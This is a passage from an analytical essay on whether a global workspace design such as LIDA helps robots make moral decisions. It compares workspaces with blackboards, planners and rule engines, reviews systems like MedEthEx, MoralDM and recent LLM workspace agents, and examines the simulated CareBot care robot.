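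Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues offered a more cautious method in 2023, which they developed further in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026. They draw up a list of indicators from several leading theories of consciousness and check how many a system has. The more it has, the more likely it is to be conscious. In 2023 they found no strong candidate among existing AI systems, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one.

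Four of their 14 indicators come from workspace theory: specialised modules that work in parallel, a workspace of limited capacity, a global broadcast, and attention that lets the system use the workspace to consult its modules in turn. LIDA's design has all four, but the 2016 software arguably lacked the last because the group had not yet programmed volitional decision-making. Other indicators count against LIDA. One is the ability to monitor how reliable one's perceptions are, which comes from theories that link consciousness to awareness of one's own mental states. LIDA's developers had left metacognition for later.

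The method assumes that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever hardware carries them out, and critics can reject it on that ground. According to integrated information theory, an ordinary computer has almost no consciousness whichever program it runs, and on Torrance's later view the machine would need something like a body. Butlin and colleagues adopt the assumption only as a working hypothesis.

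Even someone who doubts this conclusion may not be able to ignore it. Suppose they think there is a 50 per cent chance that the right computations are enough for consciousness, and a 40 per cent chance that, if so, workspace theory correctly identifies them. On those estimates, a robot that fully met the theory's conditions would have at least a 20 per cent chance of being conscious. Anyone planning to teach it through regret would have to ask whether they were entitled to take that risk.

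## Does a workspace add anything to a plain functional design?

If a workspace brings even a small risk that a robot could suffer, the robot's designers need a good reason to include one. The obvious reason would be better decisions. To test this, they could keep the robot's sensors, tasks and possible actions the same, replace LIDA's competition and broadcast with a more ordinary mechanism, and see what the robot could no longer do.

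Wallach and colleagues argued for a workspace in machines that deal with people in open and changing settings. They did not think every moral machine needs one. They accepted that machines without consciousness can often apply moral rules, and noted that a machine in a narrow setting may need none of the supra-rational faculties.

### Blackboards, planners and rule engines

The design most similar to a workspace is the blackboard system, the kind of program that gave Baars the idea. The best-known early example was Hearsay-II, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built to understand speech. Some of its specialist modules proposed syllables, others words and others phrases. Each posted its guesses on the blackboard, where the others could build on them, and a scheduler chose which module to run next.

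A planner uses a model of the world to search for a sequence of actions that will reach a goal. A rule engine keeps a list of facts and a list of if-then rules, and carries out the highest-priority rule whose condition matches the facts.

Suppose a patient tells a robot carrying lunch that they feel faint. The four designs would handle this differently:

| Design | How information spreads | What decides the next step | The faint patient |
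|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | One winning content goes to every module | A competition for attention, then another between actions | The remark must win a broadcast before the robot can respond |
| Blackboard | Every specialist can read the whole store | A scheduler | Any specialist that deals with faintness can ask to run |
| Planner | The planner keeps a single model of the world | A search for a way to reach the goal | The planner changes its plan if its goals cover the patient's health |
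| Rule engine | Every rule can read the whole list of facts | Fixed priorities | The robot calls a nurse if someone wrote a rule for this |

Shang (2026), in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, contrasts a passive blackboard, which agents have to keep checking, with a workspace that alerts every agent when something changes. But changes on Hearsay-II's blackboard already triggered the relevant specialists, which weakens the contrast. Shang's design runs its main agents in a fixed order and lets one of them pick the winning thought, and the paper reports no experiments. The more important difference between a workspace and a blackboard is that a workspace lets through only a little information at a time.

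LIDA's situational model is already something like a blackboard, which codelets read and add to. The most exact comparison would therefore keep the situational model, remove the global workspace, and let the action templates read the model directly.

Removing the workspace might even save computing power. Suppose, as before, that 5,000 attention codelets each check 200 items per cycle, and that the winning broadcast contains five items. With 1,000 action templates, LIDA makes 5,000 × 200 + 1,000 × 5 = 1,005,000 checks. Templates that read the model directly would need only 1,000 × 200 = 200,000. Above about 5,100 templates, the workspace reduces the number of checks. With 100,000 templates, it needs 1.5 million instead of 20 million. On these invented figures, a workspace saves computing power when many more processes could respond to information than are needed to select it.

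An early comparison also shows that cooperating specialists do not always perform better. Hearsay-II and another Carnegie Mellon program, Harpy, both had to understand spoken sentences from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Harpy had no blackboard, and its builders compiled all its knowledge of sounds, words and grammar into one large network. According to Dennis Klatt's 1977 review, Harpy understood 95 per cent of the test sentences and Hearsay-II 91 per cent. Harpy's approach suited a fixed task, though, because its builders had to recompile the network whenever they changed that knowledge.

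### Moral machines without a workspace

Several systems from LIDA's time made moral decisions with simpler designs. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built MedEthEx, which advises health workers whether to accept a patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The program needs a score from −2 to +2 for each option on three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good.

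The Andersons gave MedEthEx four cases on which ethicists agreed. It learned a rule from them by inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that fits a set of examples. The rule was to try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or lose a great deal of benefit. The Andersons' scoring scheme allowed 18 cases, and ethicists agreed with the rule's answer in the other 14. The result is impressive for four examples, but the problem was very small.

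The Andersons used the same method in EthEl, which reminds patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. The program recalculates the duties as time passes and decides when to remind the patient and when to alert the doctor. The Andersons later put a version of it on a small humanoid robot.

Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots, which sits between a robot's controller and its weapons and checks every proposed attack. The robot may fire only if no rule forbids the attack and at least one rule requires it. If the attack passes, the governor chooses a weapon and aiming point that keep harm to civilians low. Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated it in simulated missions, including one in which a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery and the governor blocked the attack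 because the rules protected the site. The demonstrations show that the software applied its rules as intended, but they do not show whether it could tell fighters from mourners.

*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes MoralDM, a program designed to make the same choices people do. In one of its scenarios, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp. Sending it to a larger camp instead would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp would die. People tended not to divert the convoy. MoralDM reproduces this with a list of "sacred values", such as human life, that people refuse to trade. When a choice involves one, the program becomes less sensitive to numbers and favors inaction.

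Two parts of MoralDM work on each scenario in parallel. One applies rules, and the other looks for similar scenarios that the program has already solved. If they disagree, MoralDM always gives priority to the rules, whereas LIDA resolves such conflicts through competition.

Dehghani and colleagues tested MoralDM against published studies of human choices. It matched the majority in all eight scenarios of their first test, but so would a program that always chose the option with the lower total benefit, because people had chosen that option every time. In the second test, MoralDM matched people in 11 of 12 scenarios. Its rules alone matched them in eight. In a scenario about Israeli settlements, the rules failed because the program had no information that land could be sacred. Comparison with earlier cases alone matched people in 11 scenarios, including three of the four where the rules failed.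 So a program can sometimes handle a consideration its designers left out, without a workspace.

More recent designs can also learn reasons. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, simulated a robot that delivers a package across a narrow bridge, where people may stand in its way or fall into the river. When the robot ignores someone in the water, a simulated judge tells it that it had a reason to rescue them, and the robot stores that reason. It can learn in the same way which duty comes first when two conflict. Separate modules then make its behaviour conform to the duties it has worked out. The prototype learned such reasons and acted on them. The design combines rules with learning, as Wallach and Allen wanted a hybrid to do, and people can inspect what it has learned.

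But in all these systems, people or a simulation had already done much of the work of noticing what mattered. A person enters the duty scores in MedEthEx. Dehghani and colleagues rewrote MoralDM's scenarios in simplified English, and in the second test they translated eight of the 12 into logic by hand. Dargasz's robot receives facts such as "there is a person in the water" in a form it can use directly. These systems show that choosing between known considerations does not require a workspace, but they provide little evidence about whether a workspace would help a robot pick out the considerations on a busy ward.

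### Integration, recruitment and learning

Wallach and colleagues thought a major strength of LIDA was that it could, in theory, integrate a vast array of inputs, including emotions, rules, intuitions and predicted outcomes. LIDA combines them mostly outside the competition. Structure-building codelets connect facts in the situational model before the competition starts, and deliberation brings considerations together over many cycles afterwards. A blackboard would also let specialists connect facts.

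The competition settles what the robot is doing now, and the broadcast puts its modules to work on that. Without them, the speech module might be comforting a patient while the motor module is wheeling the robot out of the room. A blackboard's scheduler can also keep the system on one task by running one specialist at a time, but the system then loses the speed of parallel work.

Another argument for a workspace is that it allows responses nobody planned. Suppose a patient says that she feels a mess and her daughter is visiting at four, and no designer wrote a rule for this remark. If every module receives it, the fetching module might offer a hairbrush, and the scheduling module might move a blood test that was due at four. Neither module has to be designed with the other in mind. This is a good reason to avoid a design in which each module sends messages only to modules chosen in advance,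 but a weaker reason to prefer a workspace to a blackboard, where every module could also read the remark.

The case for a workspace is stronger for learning, because the competition that guides LIDA's actions also selects what it learns. A designer could give a blackboard system a separate filter for learning, but the filter would need its own way of judging importance. A separate filter could, though, let the robot learn from things it overlooked when it acted.

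### Levy on acting from one's values

In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that people are responsible for an act only if they are conscious of the facts that give it its moral significance. He uses "conscious" to mean roughly that the information is available to the whole mind, and he relies on global workspace theory to explain why this availability matters.

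He argues that a person's values are spread over many beliefs, commitments and habits that different mental processes use. Only information that reaches all of these processes can be checked against everything the person cares about. If it stays in one process, that process may guide the act without the person's other values affecting it, so the act does not express the person's values as a whole.

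One of Levy's examples is Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who in 1987 drove to his parents-in-law's home, apparently while asleep, and attacked them, killing his mother-in-law. A jury acquitted him. Parks could still use complicated skills, such as driving, but on Levy's account, information about what he was doing was not available to the attitudes that would normally have stopped him.

The argument fits LIDA well. An alarm or an automatised action bypasses the broadcast, so the robot's wider values cannot interrupt it. Any codelet can object to a choice that uses broadcast information, at least if the choice takes more than one cycle.

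However, Levy's argument requires only that information be widely available, not that it first win a competition for a narrow channel. That competition may be the only way a human brain can make information widely available, but a machine might have another. A rule engine can check each proposed act against every value on its list before acting. LIDA cannot guarantee this, because a stored rule may not come to consciousness in time. If an act expresses an agent's values when all of them have been taken into account, a simple rule engine might meet this condition more reliably than LIDA. But a rule engine can only check values that are on its list in a form that matches the situation.

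### Is "consciousness" only a name for selection?

A sceptic could replace "becomes conscious" with "wins the selection" and "conscious broadcast" with "message to all modules" in the LIDA proposal, and the software would run exactly as before. Engineers already use the mechanism without calling it conscious. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that monitors whether software tools are working by having parallel processes compete and broadcast the result. The paper traces the idea to Baars and LIDA but uses it "as an engineering pattern rather than a cognitive model".

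The sceptic is right that the word "workspace" adds nothing for someone building a robot. In a theory of people, though, it commits Baars and Franklin to claims about which brain events accompany awareness, and experiments can test those claims.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, doubted that consciousness is mainly for choosing actions. In *Crude, Cheesy, Second-Rate Consciousness* (2008), she stressed how hard it is to find a use for an equivalent of consciousness in modern computers. In *A Role for Consciousness in Action Selection* (2012), she proposed that conscious attention exists to direct learning, and that action selection would often work the same way without it, and faster.

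Bryson's evidence came partly from elderly monkeys. In one study, monkeys had learned which object to choose from pairs in an ordered series. Young monkeys took longer over some pairs than others. Old monkeys were quicker on all of them and just as accurate, so the young monkeys did not need the extra time to get the answer right. But when the experimenters changed which choices earned a reward, the young monkeys adapted and the old ones did not. Bryson suggests that animals hesitate when they are uncertain and use the delay to look for something better, and that old monkeys stop looking because they have usually learned their world well.

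Similarly, rats in another study learned a touch-screen task only when an obstacle in front of the screen slowed them down. Bryson acknowledged that nobody had yet shown in the laboratory that this period of searching is the period of awareness, so her account is a plausible but unproven interpretation of the results.

On this view, a machine needs conscious attention only if it has to learn and cannot learn fast enough to keep up with its surroundings. It should then concentrate on its current action, and do so for longer when it cannot predict what will happen. A hospital robot would probably meet these conditions, since patients and routines change constantly. If it acted only from habit, like the old monkeys, it could keep bringing lunch to a patient who had started to fast. Bryson's account therefore supports LIDA's use of the broadcast for learning but casts doubt on using it for every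 choice of action.

A plain design might also learn to adapt. In *A role for action selection in consciousness*, Wortham and Bryson investigated an agent made of two simple planners, one that acts in the world and another that monitors the first and adjusts its plan to meet a fixed objective. The agent maintained its performance when its surroundings changed. So it had a basic form of the self-monitoring that LIDA's developers had postponed, although it could not question its objective.

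### Workspaces in neural networks

Machine-learning researchers have since built workspaces into neural networks and measured the effects. Anirudh Goyal, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published one of the best-known designs in 2021, in which many specialist modules compete to write to a small number of memory slots that every module then reads. Without a workspace, each module usually attends to every other one directly, which takes 100² = 10,000 comparisons per step for 100 modules. With eight slots, writing and reading take 2 × 100 × 8 = 1,600.

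Goyal and colleagues tested the design on tasks such as deciding whether clusters of dots form an equilateral triangle, following objects that disappear under others, and predicting how balls will bounce. Networks with a workspace generally did as well as or better than similar networks with direct connections, and they used less computation. This is good evidence that a narrow shared channel can help modules cooperate.

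In 2024, Rousslan Dossa and colleagues tested a workspace design in a setting closer to robotics, where agents used sight and sound to navigate realistic simulated buildings. They compared it with a standard recurrent network, which carries a memory forward from one moment to the next. The workspace agents performed better and more reliably when working memory was small. This fits Bryson's account, since she would expect selective attention to be useful when resources are scarce.

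Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, removed parts of a workspace to see what would happen. The agents crossed a small grid while remembering two cues, a colour and a kind of object, and then reported both. Phua trained 20 agents and varied the number of slots:

| Workspace slots | Both cues reported correctly |
|---|---|
| 4 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 28.1% |
| 0 | 0.0% |

The drop was large because Phua built the agents so that cues could reach them only through the workspace. Without it they never received the information, so they would have failed whatever the merits of the design. The experiment shows that capacity matters once an agent depends on a workspace, but not that an agent needs one. It also did not test competition, since new information went into the first empty slot.

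Phua also tested the effect of adding random noise to the slots. Noise only 4 per cent as strong as the signal cut accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent, because the broadcast carried the noise along with the information. Training the agents with noise did not help. A version with an additional module that monitored the workspace stayed above 80 per cent even when the noise was half as strong as the signal. It was also robust with that module switched off, so it is unclear why this version was robust. In a hospital robot, a mistaken belief that a patient has agreed to a procedure could act like noise, and a broadcast would deliver the mistake to every module at once.

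### Workspace agents made from language models

In *CTM-AI*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a workspace agent from several copies of a language model. Each copy handles one kind of input or tool and produces a short summary, with its own estimate of how useful the summary is. The system picks one summary at random, with higher scores more likely to be chosen, and broadcasts it. Copies with useful information then consult each other directly, and the process repeats for up to three rounds.

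Yu and colleagues compared this with other ways of organising the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They tested each on detecting sarcasm in video clips, using software tools, and completing tasks on websites. The sarcasm column gives an F1 score, which combines the share of sarcastic clips the system finds with the share of clips it labels sarcastic that really are.

| Organisation | Sarcasm (F1) | Tools (% passed) | Websites (% completed) |
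|---|---|---|---|
| A single model | 71.7 | 32.9 | 12.1 |
| Several models, answers combined | 69.3 | 38.1 | 20.7 |
| A central manager | 55.6 | 56.5 | 16.4 |
| Workspace | 72.2 | 62.9 | 25.1 |

The workspace beat the central manager on all three tasks. This comparison is the closest anyone has come to testing a workspace against a planner while keeping everything else fixed. The workspace also roughly doubled the single model's score on tools and websites. On sarcasm, their scores differed by only half a point, although the workspace used almost ten model calls per clip instead of one.

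Yu and colleagues also switched off each part of the system in turn on the sarcasm task. Performance fell by 6.7 points without the repeated rounds, 5.6 without the competition, 3.9 without the direct consultation and 3.5 without the broadcast. They conclude that every part is necessary. But even the smallest loss leaves the system at 68.7, below the single model's 71.7. The parts depend on one another, and removing one lowers the score by more than the whole arrangement raised it. Ablations like these therefore cannot replace a comparison with a good plain design.

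Hao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning*, also drew on global workspace theory, but their system is closer to a blackboard, with agents that read and write one shared store and a central program that chooses which runs next. They tested it on 100 problems of each of three kinds: making 24 from four numbers, making a target number from six fives, and moving beads between pegs. Using the model DeepSeek-V3.2, the system solved 36, 30 and 20 of the 100, respectively. The model alone solved 25, 12 and 6. A method that explores a tree of possible steps solved 30, 25 and 18, so the system beat it by only two problems on the bead puzzle.

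Hao and colleagues did not test their system without the shared store, so the gains could come from dividing the work or from checking answers. The gains are also small beside what the same model achieved by itself with its step-by-step reasoning on, when it solved 92, 96 and 79 per cent. The system still raised these scores to 100, 100 and 87.

*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) compared two ways of choosing which agents on a blackboard respond. In one, the agents decided for themselves, as LIDA's specialists do, and in the other a control unit chose them. The answers were about as good either way, but the agents that decided for themselves used much more text, and therefore more computing power. Agents can apparently recognise when they have something to contribute. But asking every specialist each time takes a lot of computation when the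 specialists are language models, whereas LIDA's codelets need little.

### Checking that the broadcast does any work

A system can contain a workspace and hardly use it. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, trained small language models, each with four modules and a broadcast, to answer questions about people and objects. In one design, a single module could read all the records, and the models answered every test question correctly. They still answered 2,017 of 2,048 correctly when He and Wu blanked out everything the modules received from the broadcast, because the module with all the records had been working out the answers alone.

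Accuracy and ablation tests also cannot show how modules use a broadcast. Suppose one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. When the system is asked where the football is, the first module might send the name of the person holding it, and the second then looks up that person's location. Or the first module might have got the location some other way and send that, and the second repeats it. In both cases the system answers correctly, and cutting the connection makes it fail.

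He and Wu separated these possibilities by moving a message from one situation into another. In the situation they tested, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The message comes from a situation in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The second module will output "room" if it does not use the message, "kitchen" if it repeats a finished answer from the message, and "hospital" if it combines the message with its own information.

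He and Wu divided the records between modules in some models, and those models' answers matched the combination 97 per cent of the time. Two other models differed only in their training data, but one learned to combine and the other learned to repeat. So the architecture alone did not determine the broadcast's function.

In He and Wu's small systems, the modules needed neither competition nor broadcast to cooperate. The modules still combined information when He and Wu replaced the learned competition with equal shares for every module, and when they replaced the broadcast with direct messages between modules. But with only four modules there was little to compete over, and a system with thousands of codelets might behave differently.

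### The missing moral test

None of these comparisons used a moral task. Detecting sarcasm comes closest, because it requires reading tone and expression, and the workspace barely helped with it. The systems that faced moral choices, from MedEthEx to Dargasz's robot, had no workspace. Franklin's group simulated a care robot with a workspace in 2015, but did not compare it with a version that lacked one.

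MoralDM's scenarios would not suit such a comparison, because each is a short paragraph containing little beyond the relevant facts. A better test would put the same robot on a simulated ward full of irrelevant events and run it in three versions: with LIDA's workspace, with a blackboard and scheduler, and with templates that read the situational model directly. Each version would need the same detectors, so that any difference in the results came from the design. The experimenters could then measure how often each version noticed that a patient was in distress, how often it interrupted its work unnecessarily, and how much computing power it used.

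He and Wu's method could show whether the moral information had made the difference. Suppose one module stores what patients have asked for and another stores who is in which bed. Mrs Khan, in bed 3, has asked not to be woken, and Mr Lee is in bed 5. On another day, Mr Lee made the request and was in bed 7. The experimenters copy that day's message into the present situation. A robot that ignored the message would avoid bed 3, and one that repeated a finished answer would avoid bed 7. Only a robot that combined the request with its current record of who is in which bed would avoid bed 5.

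## The simulated care robot of 2015

Madl and Franklin (2015) used LIDA to build CareBot, a program that fetches food, drinks and medicine for elderly or disabled patients on a simulated ward. They describe it in *Constrained Incrementalist Moral Decision Making for a Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architecture*, a chapter of *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems*, edited by Robert Trappl. CareBot is the only moral application of LIDA among the nine implemented systems that Hajdas reviewed.

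### A smaller problem

Wallach and colleagues had hoped that LIDA would one day handle almost any kind of moral decision. Madl and Franklin set that hope aside for the time being because people disagree about what is right and ethical theories are often too vague to program. They thought that even if everyone accepted one theory, building it into a machine would be very difficult with the technology of the time.

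They also thought the moral problem was urgent, so they looked for a short-term solution that limited it to the jobs one robot can do. The International Federation of Robotics counted about three million service robots sold in 2012, a fifth more than the year before. As such robots become more autonomous, makers find it harder to foresee what the robots will do.

The simulated robot was based on the Care-O-Bot, a home helper robot with an arm, adjustable walking supports, two cameras and a laser scanner. The Care-O-Bot had already fetched and carried objects in demonstrations, and in principle it could also help someone stand up, set a table or call a doctor. Its designers don't need to give it rules about warfare or tax, because it can't act in either area.

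Limiting the robot's actions makes choosing between them easier, but does less to help the robot notice what matters. A robot that can only carry trays may still approach a patient who is hearing bad news, and it needs to recognise the situation to stay away.

### Four levels of constraint

Madl and Franklin proposed limiting what the robot can do at four levels. Three are Sloman's reactive, deliberative and metacognitive levels. They added a noncognitive level for limits on the robot's body.

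| Level | Example of a constraint | In CareBot |
|---|---|---|
| Noncognitive | Motors too weak to injure anyone | Limited speed, and light loads only |
| Reactive | An arm movement that cannot become a full swing | Perceptual memory and action templates written for the ward |
| Deliberative | Rules recalled from memory, which exclude some options | Not programmed |
| Metacognitive | A check on whether a rule passes Kant's categorical imperative | Beyond what the LIDA software supported |

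Mechanical limits work even when the software fails. Wyrobek and colleagues, for example, designed a personal robot with so little force, speed and range of movement that it could not do much physical harm. But a robot with such limits may also be too weak to lift a patient who has fallen.

At the reactive level, designers can leave dangerous actions out, or let a negative feeling block them while the robot is running. Feelings can also prompt helpful actions. A detector for sudden downward movement and another for cries for help might both activate a "concern" node. Once concern is strong enough to reach the broadcast, it triggers the template for calling emergency services within one cycle.

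At the deliberative level, the robot would recall relevant rules. In a dilemma it would imagine several courses of action and choose the one that best fits all the rules. It could even follow a utilitarian rule by estimating how each person would feel after each action, but this takes time. With four options, six people and 20 cycles to imagine each person's reaction, the robot would need 4 × 6 × 20 = 480 cycles, or 48 seconds at ten cycles a second. Madl and Franklin suggested limiting the time and the number of people, and letting the robot's built-in feelings take over when a dilemma exceeds the limit. This keeps the robot responsive, but feelings would then settle the cases that affect the most people, where careful comparison would be most useful.

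At the metacognitive level, the robot would test a rule by simulating its use in many situations, but this was judged intractable with the computing power and cognitive models then available.

CareBot itself had only the first two kinds of constraint. Engineers apply similar limits to ordinary industrial robots, so LIDA contributes little to them.

### Writing the moral tests first

Their method for extending the robot is more original. It starts from the incrementalist approach of Powers (2011), whose *Adaptation of Programmed Constraints* proposed adapting a machine's constraints step by step as it gains new, morally relevant abilities. This lets engineers make progress while their knowledge of ethics and engineering is incomplete.

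Madl and Franklin combined this with test-driven development, a common practice in software engineering. Programmers write a test for each new feature before they write the feature. For a moral agent, the method has three steps:

1. For each function of the robot, the designers describe a simulated situation and list which outcomes are acceptable.
2. They develop the behaviour until the robot passes.
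3. After every later change, they run all the old tests again.

In one test, a person falls. The robot passes if it immediately calls for help, checks for injuries and vital signs, and calls an ambulance if necessary. Later, the designers add a function that sends the robot to recharge when its battery is low. If the robot now leaves to recharge while someone is lying on the floor, it fails the old test, and the designers know they must restrict the new function.

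This is a practical way to deal with the fact that a codelet or template added to LIDA can upset choices that used to be right. But the old test catches the mistake only if the simulated battery is low when the person falls. Designers who wrote the test before the recharging function existed would have had no reason to include a low battery. If ten such yes-or-no conditions could affect the robot's choice, each test would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. A computer can run that many, but someone has to think of the ten conditions first.

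The robot may also behave differently from run to run, because LIDA's processes run independently and a coalition may arrive slightly earlier or later. A robot that ignores a fallen patient in one run out of 100 on average would still have about a 61 per cent chance of passing 50 runs in a row (0.99⁵⁰).

Madl and Franklin suggested taking test cases from the law, as the philosopher Peter Asaro had proposed, and from UNESCO's collection of cases for teaching bioethics. With this approach, designers do not have to agree on a moral theory first. This approach also favours serious harms, since people rarely go to court over lesser ones, such as a nurse ignoring a crying patient.

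The robot could keep running the tests while it works and switch itself off if it fails one. This would protect patients from a robot that has learned something harmful. But switching off can be dangerous if a patient is leaning on the robot's walking supports, so the designers would also need to define and test a safe way to stop.

They do not report writing any moral tests for CareBot.

### The Moral Turing Test

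The Moral Turing Test is much more general than the tests described so far, which check for specific behaviour. In the version Madl and Franklin describe, observers compare a machine's behaviour with that of humans without knowing which is which. The machine passes if they do not judge it less moral than the humans on average. In 2015 Madl and Franklin knew of no artificial moral agent that came close to passing the test in full.

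Allen, Varner and Zinser had proposed this comparative version to fix a flaw in their original test. A machine fails the original test if judges can identify it, even if they do so because it behaves better than people.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, gave 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why an act was or was not wrong. The acts ranged from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The language model GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was the best answer from a group of 68 students.

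Participants who did not know that a computer was involved rated GPT-4's passages higher on seven of ten qualities, including trustworthiness, fairness and rationality. They saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. Aharoni and colleagues then told them that a computer had written one passage in each pair, and 80 per cent of them identified it more than half the time. GPT-4 had therefore passed the comparative test, but it failed the original one, possibly because its answers were better.

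Later models can also identify most of what experts consider relevant. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) used dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of points a good analysis should cover. Three leading models scored 68 to 72 per cent on these checklists when they wrote an ordinary analysis. When they wrote checklists of their own, they covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' content. But four much smaller models covered 81 to 86 per cent, so this measure may not separate good moral reasoners from mediocre ones.

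The 2015 remark is therefore out of date on moral discussion. A care robot faces the further difficulty of having to act in situations that nobody has described to it in words. The comparative test could cover this too, if judges watched a robot and a nurse work the same shift.

### One patient to feed, another calling

CareBot moves around a simple two-dimensional map with patients, a kitchen, a medicine cabinet, a toilet and a power outlet. It has to keep the patients healthy, help them with daily activities, avoid obstacles and recharge its own battery. It can also notice that a patient has no vital signs and alert a caregiver. The simulation gives it simplified sight and hearing, so it does not have to recognise objects in real images or words in real speech.

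In the main example, CareBot has reached patient 2 with food when patient 3 calls out. Two coalitions then compete for the broadcast. One contains patient 2, the robot's position next to them, and the goal of feeding them. The other contains the call and patient 3.

If the call is not urgent, the coalition for feeding patient 2 should win, and the robot hands over the food. If it is an emergency, a special detector gives the call a much higher activation, so the robot attends to patient 3.

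Madl and Franklin give no activations for these coalitions, but invented values show how the choice depends on the emergency detector's certainty. Suppose the feeding coalition has an activation of 0.70, an ordinary call has 0.45, and the detector adds up to 0.35 to a call in proportion to its certainty. A call that is clearly an emergency then has 0.80 and wins. If the detector is only 60 per cent certain, the call has 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.66 and loses to the feeding coalition.

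Most people would want the robot to check on a patient who was 60 per cent likely to be in danger. If ignoring an emergency is 1,000 times worse than delivering food a little late, the robot should check whenever the chance of an emergency is above one in 1,000. The designers could get this result by giving the call more weight, but they would have to work out the stakes themselves, because the competition compares only activations. In this example the error would probably be brief, because the call stays in the situational model for a while and could win the competition once the robot has handed over the food.

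Madl and Franklin describe how the simulation was supposed to work much more clearly than what it showed. They write that the feeding coalition would "presumably" win and that the action would "presumably" be to give patient 2 the food, although their program had a panel for logging what happened. They do not report the number of runs, an error rate or a comparison with another design. Hajdas also found no evaluation beyond the simulation's existence.

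The chapter is therefore evidence that LIDA's software could run an agent on a simple ward and choose an action within a single cycle, but not that the agent chose well. The chapter describes the emergency in the conditional, so it is uncertain whether the emergency detector had been programmed.

### Dessert for a diabetic

Madl and Franklin make the example more clearly moral by supposing that patient 2 is diabetic and has asked for a very sugary dessert. They did not implement this extension, but they propose that detectors for sugary food could activate the "concern" node, and that a new template could then make the robot contact a caregiver or doctor, who might explain the danger or suggest something else.

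The robot has to connect the sugar with this patient's illness, because a link from sugar to concern alone would make it raise the alarm whenever any patient asked for dessert. Even that connection can mislead it, since a diabetic whose blood sugar has fallen too low may need something sweet at once. The robot would have to know why the patient wanted the dessert, or at least pass on the request quickly.

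If the robot could not reach anyone, it would have to deliberate about whether to respect the patient's wish or ask the patient to wait. This requires volitional decision-making, which IDA had but LIDA's software still lacked. It also requires a way to try out actions in the workspace, which was not developed enough.

Both suggestions also lean towards protecting the patient from their own choice. Many adults with diabetes know the risks and sometimes eat dessert anyway. MedEthEx, which learned when to question a patient's refusal of treatment, challenges a refusal only if the decision is not fully autonomous. By that standard, the robot should hand over the dessert if the patient understands the danger.

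Other researchers later programmed a similar choice in Soar. According to Hajdas, their simulated home robot uses health data about family members to decide whether to grant a request for food, refuse it or offer an alternative.

### How much the broadcast did

Madl and Franklin write that CareBot is "consciously aware" of whatever wins the competition. They mean this only in the functional sense, and state in a footnote that LIDA makes no commitment to phenomenal consciousness. Franklin, Madl and colleagues (2014) had made the same disclaimer for animals and machines in *LIDA*. CareBot's "concern" would be an activation that affects its choices, whether or not the robot feels anything.

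Franklin and colleagues designed the broadcast mainly to filter what the agent perceives, recruit resources for choosing an action, and enable learning. CareBot made little use of these functions. The simulation contained few things to perceive, and only two coalitions competed in the example. The designers had written the templates for this small ward, so the robot did not need help from an unexpected part of the system. Madl and Franklin do not report any learning.

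A programmer could produce both outcomes of the feeding example with one rule: if the call is an emergency, go to the caller, and otherwise deliver the food. This rule would not cope with a busier ward, where the broadcast might be more useful, but CareBot did not have to handle one either.

The broadcast may even make the robot slightly worse at this task. A nurse handing over a plate would probably tell patient 3, "I'll be with you in a minute." Speaking would not interfere with handing over the food, but when patient 3's call loses the competition, CareBot cannot respond until the call wins a later broadcast.

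## Why most of the moral machinery was never built

CareBot's gaps were no surprise, since Wallach and colleagues had written in 2010 that nobody had yet completed a generally intelligent system and that no computer could make sophisticated moral decisions. They also quoted the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's estimate that, with enough funding, scientists could build a generally intelligent system within ten years. On that timetable, the moral parts would have been added to a system that was already generally intelligent. Instead, Franklin's group spent those years working on the general parts.

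CCRG, Franklin's research group, lists 53 papers from 2012 to 2023. Judging by their titles, only the chapter on CareBot is about moral decisions, while five are about controlling movement and another five about spatial memory.

### What became of the missing parts

In their 2010 and 2011 papers, Wallach and his co-authors named five things that a moral LIDA agent would need but did not yet have.

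| Missing part | The plan in 2010–11 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Moral attention codelets | Design them, starting with ones for facial and vocal expressions | A few detectors for the care robot, some of them only proposed |
| Theory of mind | Build it from LIDA's existing modules | No later paper on the group's list has it as its main subject |
| Attentional learning | Not yet designed | A working agent in 2012 |
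| Metacognition | Add it once deliberation works | Still beyond the software in 2015 |
| Language | Postpone it until the rest of LIDA works | A 2018 model of how monkeys learn alarm calls |

Attentional learning got furthest. Whenever content from the default codelet was broadcast, the 2012 agent created a new codelet that looked for the most active part of that content. If a hospital robot's default codelet picked up a patient crying and this was broadcast, the robot could gain a codelet for crying that nobody had designed. This partly answers the question of who supplies the moral codelets. But the robot would learn to look only for things that had already stood out to it, so it would still have no codelet for a quiet conversation behind a curtain.

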